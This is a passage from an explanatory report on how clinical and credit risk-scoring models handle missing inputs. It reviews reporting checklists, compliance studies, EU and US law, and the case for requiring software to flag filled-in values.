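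Developers have to plan for missing inputs early to answer item 27a well. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (Martin, Bladon and colleagues, 2026) advises them to decide at the start whether the model will be used only on complete records or also on incomplete ones. The choice affects how they should test the model and how many patients they need. In some of the paper's simulations, models built from incomplete records needed twice the usual minimum number of patients to perform as well as models built from complete ones.

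*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 questions for people assessing a model that someone else has built, 16 about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. Both parts include a question on whether participants with missing data were "handled appropriately in the analysis" and another on whether the inputs were "available at the time the model was intended to be used". The second question should identify a model that is meant to predict complications before an operation but uses the operation's length as an input. An assessor might also object to an input that most patients lack, such as the cholesterol ratio in young women. But the assessor answers once for the whole model, so a good rating gives no information about any one patient's record.

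Two checklists for clinical trials of AI systems go a little further. Researchers following SPIRIT-AI, described in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, should set a minimum standard for the input data before the trial starts and specify what happens to a participant's care if the data fall short. Those following CONSORT-AI, described in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, should then report how much data was missing and how they dealt with it. A trial team that follows both has at least decided what to do when a participant's input is missing, but neither item requires the system to mark a score produced from incomplete data.

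### How often do studies comply?

Many studies leave out even the general explanation. Perley-Robertson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one criminal justice risk tool in which only 28% of the studies reported how much data was missing.

*Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) examined 23 medical models that are already in use and recommended by NICE. Of the articles on developing the models, 52% did not report how missing data was handled, and neither did 48% of the articles on testing them. In use, 43% of the models accept missing inputs. Only three of the 23 handled missing data consistently from development to use.

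More recent reviews cover models for particular diseases. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) checked 53 studies against TRIPOD+AI for machine-learning models and the 2015 version of TRIPOD for conventional ones. The table also draws on *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes* and *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*. A dash means the figure is unavailable.

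| Models for | Reported how the study handled missing data | Explained what to do about missing data in use |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, machine learning | 2 of 22 studies | 0 of 22 studies |
| COVID-19, conventional | 11 of 31 studies | Not on the 2015 checklist |
| Kidney failure | 24 of 50 studies | – |
| Low blood sugar in diabetes | 17 of 45 models | – |
| Acute pancreatitis | – | 3 of 30 studies |

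The COVID-19 figures make the reporting look worse than it was. All those studies were published between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed. A study got credit for an item only if it reported every part of it, so some of the 20 machine-learning studies that failed item 11 may have given a partial account. Still, none of the 22 fully explained what a hospital should do when a new patient's record is missing data.

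Researchers also seldom explain why data are missing. *Overcoming Missing Data* reviewed 51 studies of heart-risk models for people with type 2 diabetes. Of these, 22 gave the percentage of missing data, which ranged from under 1% to almost 98%. Only four discussed whether the values were missing at random.

### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers information about identifiable people, including risk scores. Article 5 requires organisations to keep this information accurate. Article 16 gives people the right to have incomplete information about them completed.

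Suppose an applicant's income is missing and the lender's software enters the average for her age, €2,400 a month. The record is probably inaccurate if the software saves that figure as her income, but correct if it saves "€2,400, estimated", because the figure is labelled as an estimate. The accuracy rule is therefore a good reason to store a marker beside a filled-in value, but it doesn't expressly require the lender to show anyone that marker. An applicant who doesn't know about the gap can hardly ask to have it filled.

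The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this right more useful to people with credit scores.

In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just because the lender formally makes the final decision. In the 2025 case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It said that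 a complicated formula would not be enough, but that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

If the software had filled in that customer's income with an average, an explanation that left this out would not describe what the software did. The 2025 ruling therefore supports a right to learn about filled-in values, although neither case was about missing inputs. But the customer has to ask for the explanation, and it goes to the customer, not to the employee who reads the score. The right may not help patients either, since a doctor who weighs a heart-risk score against other evidence is probably not making a purely automated decision.

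### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used to assess creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits or the risk that someone will commit a crime. A form that a probation officer adds up by hand isn't an AI system, so the Act doesn't cover it.

Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to build and test a system with data that are representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete", and to check those data for gaps that matter. Article 13 requires instructions that help users interpret the system's output and, where appropriate, specify what input data it needs. Developers can comply with both articles by describing the system in general.

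When the system is in use, Article 26 requires an organisation that controls the input data to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can interpret its output correctly. None of the four articles mentions filled-in values. A regulator could argue that nobody can correctly interpret a score without knowing which inputs were blank, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

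These duties don't apply yet. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that EU member states gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the main deadline for high-risk systems such as credit scoring is now 2 December 2027, and the duties on data and human oversight are unchanged. AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

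### American rules on clinical software and credit

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the FDA said that the software should identify relevant unknowns for the doctor, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values".

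This passage comes closer than any of the European provisions above to requiring software to flag a missing input, because it concerns the patient the doctor is treating. But FDA guidance is not binding, and the passage explains how software can qualify for an exemption. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026.

A 2024 federal rule required developers of health-record software to give users background information about predictive models, such as their purpose, inputs and test results. A doctor could use this to learn how a model works, but not what is missing from a patient's record. In late 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements.

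The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit agencies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and allows consumers to dispute entries as incomplete or inaccurate. US lenders that refuse an application must generally give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The federal government's sample refusal form includes "No credit file" and "Limited credit experience" among the possible reasons.

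An applicant may learn that the lender refused her because her file was thin, but only after the refusal and only if the thin file was a main reason. If the software replaced a missing income with an average and the lender then refused her because her debts were too high for that income, the refusal form might mention only the debts.

### When the law allows an average to protect people

Many US insurers use credit information to price home and car insurance. In 2002, a national organisation of state legislators wrote a model law on this practice, and many states have adopted versions of it. Under Illinois's version, the Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance Act, an insurer may not count missing credit information for or against a customer unless it treats the customer as having neutral credit information, leaves credit out and uses only other factors, or gets the regulator's approval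 for another approach by presenting evidence that the absence is related to risk.

Suppose an insurer charges $900 a year to customers with good credit, $1,000 to those with neutral credit and $1,400 to those with bad credit. Customers with no credit record cost it $1,100 on average. Without the rule, it could charge a woman with no record $1,100, or even $1,400. If it treats her as neutral, she pays $1,000, and the insurer or its other customers cover the remaining $100.

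The insurer knows that the neutral price is less accurate than $1,100. The law still allows the neutral price in order to protect people who have never borrowed, perhaps because they are young, have recently immigrated or prefer to pay cash. The rule settles who should bear the cost of the missing information, not what the best estimate would be.

The protection is incomplete. The model law lets the insurer define "neutral", so it doesn't have to mean average. And if customers without a record cost the insurer $950, a neutral price of $1,000 overcharges them.

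The same approach would work badly in medicine. An insurance customer wants a low risk score because it makes her policy cheaper, but a patient with undetected high cholesterol is better off with a high score because it may get her treated. An average value protects people only if the alternative would be worse for them, which depends on what the score is used for.

### Should software have to flag missing inputs?

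None of the European provisions or research checklists above expressly requires software to warn the reader that a particular score includes a filled-in value. Other device rules, national laws or contracts may do so for some tools. The argument for a general duty is that a warning is easy to add and often useful. The software has to detect a blank before filling it, so it could usually name the missing input beside the score. The reader could then look for the answer, and the person being scored may already know it, as many recipients did in the Robodebt scheme. The PSA's printed list of factors and the NHS Health Check's explanation of limited scores were similar requirements, and neither needed advanced statistics.

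Doctors might soon ignore warnings about missing values, because about 80% of scores would carry one with records like those Collins and Altman used to test QRISK2. This is a good argument against a vague notice such as "some values estimated", but a weaker one against "Missing: cholesterol", because the doctor would know which test to order. The law could also require a prominent warning only when the missing value might change the decision, but regulators would have to agree on how to calculate that.

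Such a law would also be hard to write. If it covered only "imputed" values, developers could avoid it by using a model that accepts blanks without filling them in. It would be better to cover all missing inputs, however the model handles them. Diagnosis codes would still be a problem, because many have no way to record a "no". Counting every diagnosis without an explicit "no" as missing would add a long list of warnings to nearly every score, but ignoring these cases would leave out some of the assumptions most likely to make a score too low.

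Staff could also remove a warning by entering a guess. An officer tired of seeing "2 items unknown" might enter two zeros, which would falsely record the unknown items as "no". Regulators could partly guard against this by checking whether the share of "no" answers jumps after the rule takes effect.

Others would object to the added burden. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only allowed more time. Naming a missing input would take much less work than estimating how much the score might change, so it makes sense to require the list of missing inputs first and to require the estimate only for tools used in serious decisions.

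A warning that inputs are missing could sometimes harm the person it is meant to help. A cautious lender who sees "income unknown" may refuse an applicant they would have approved on the score alone. In credit and insurance, it may therefore be better to tell the applicant, who can supply the missing inputs, and the regulator, who can check how the company treats people with incomplete data. In medicine, the doctor should see which inputs are missing because she can order the test.
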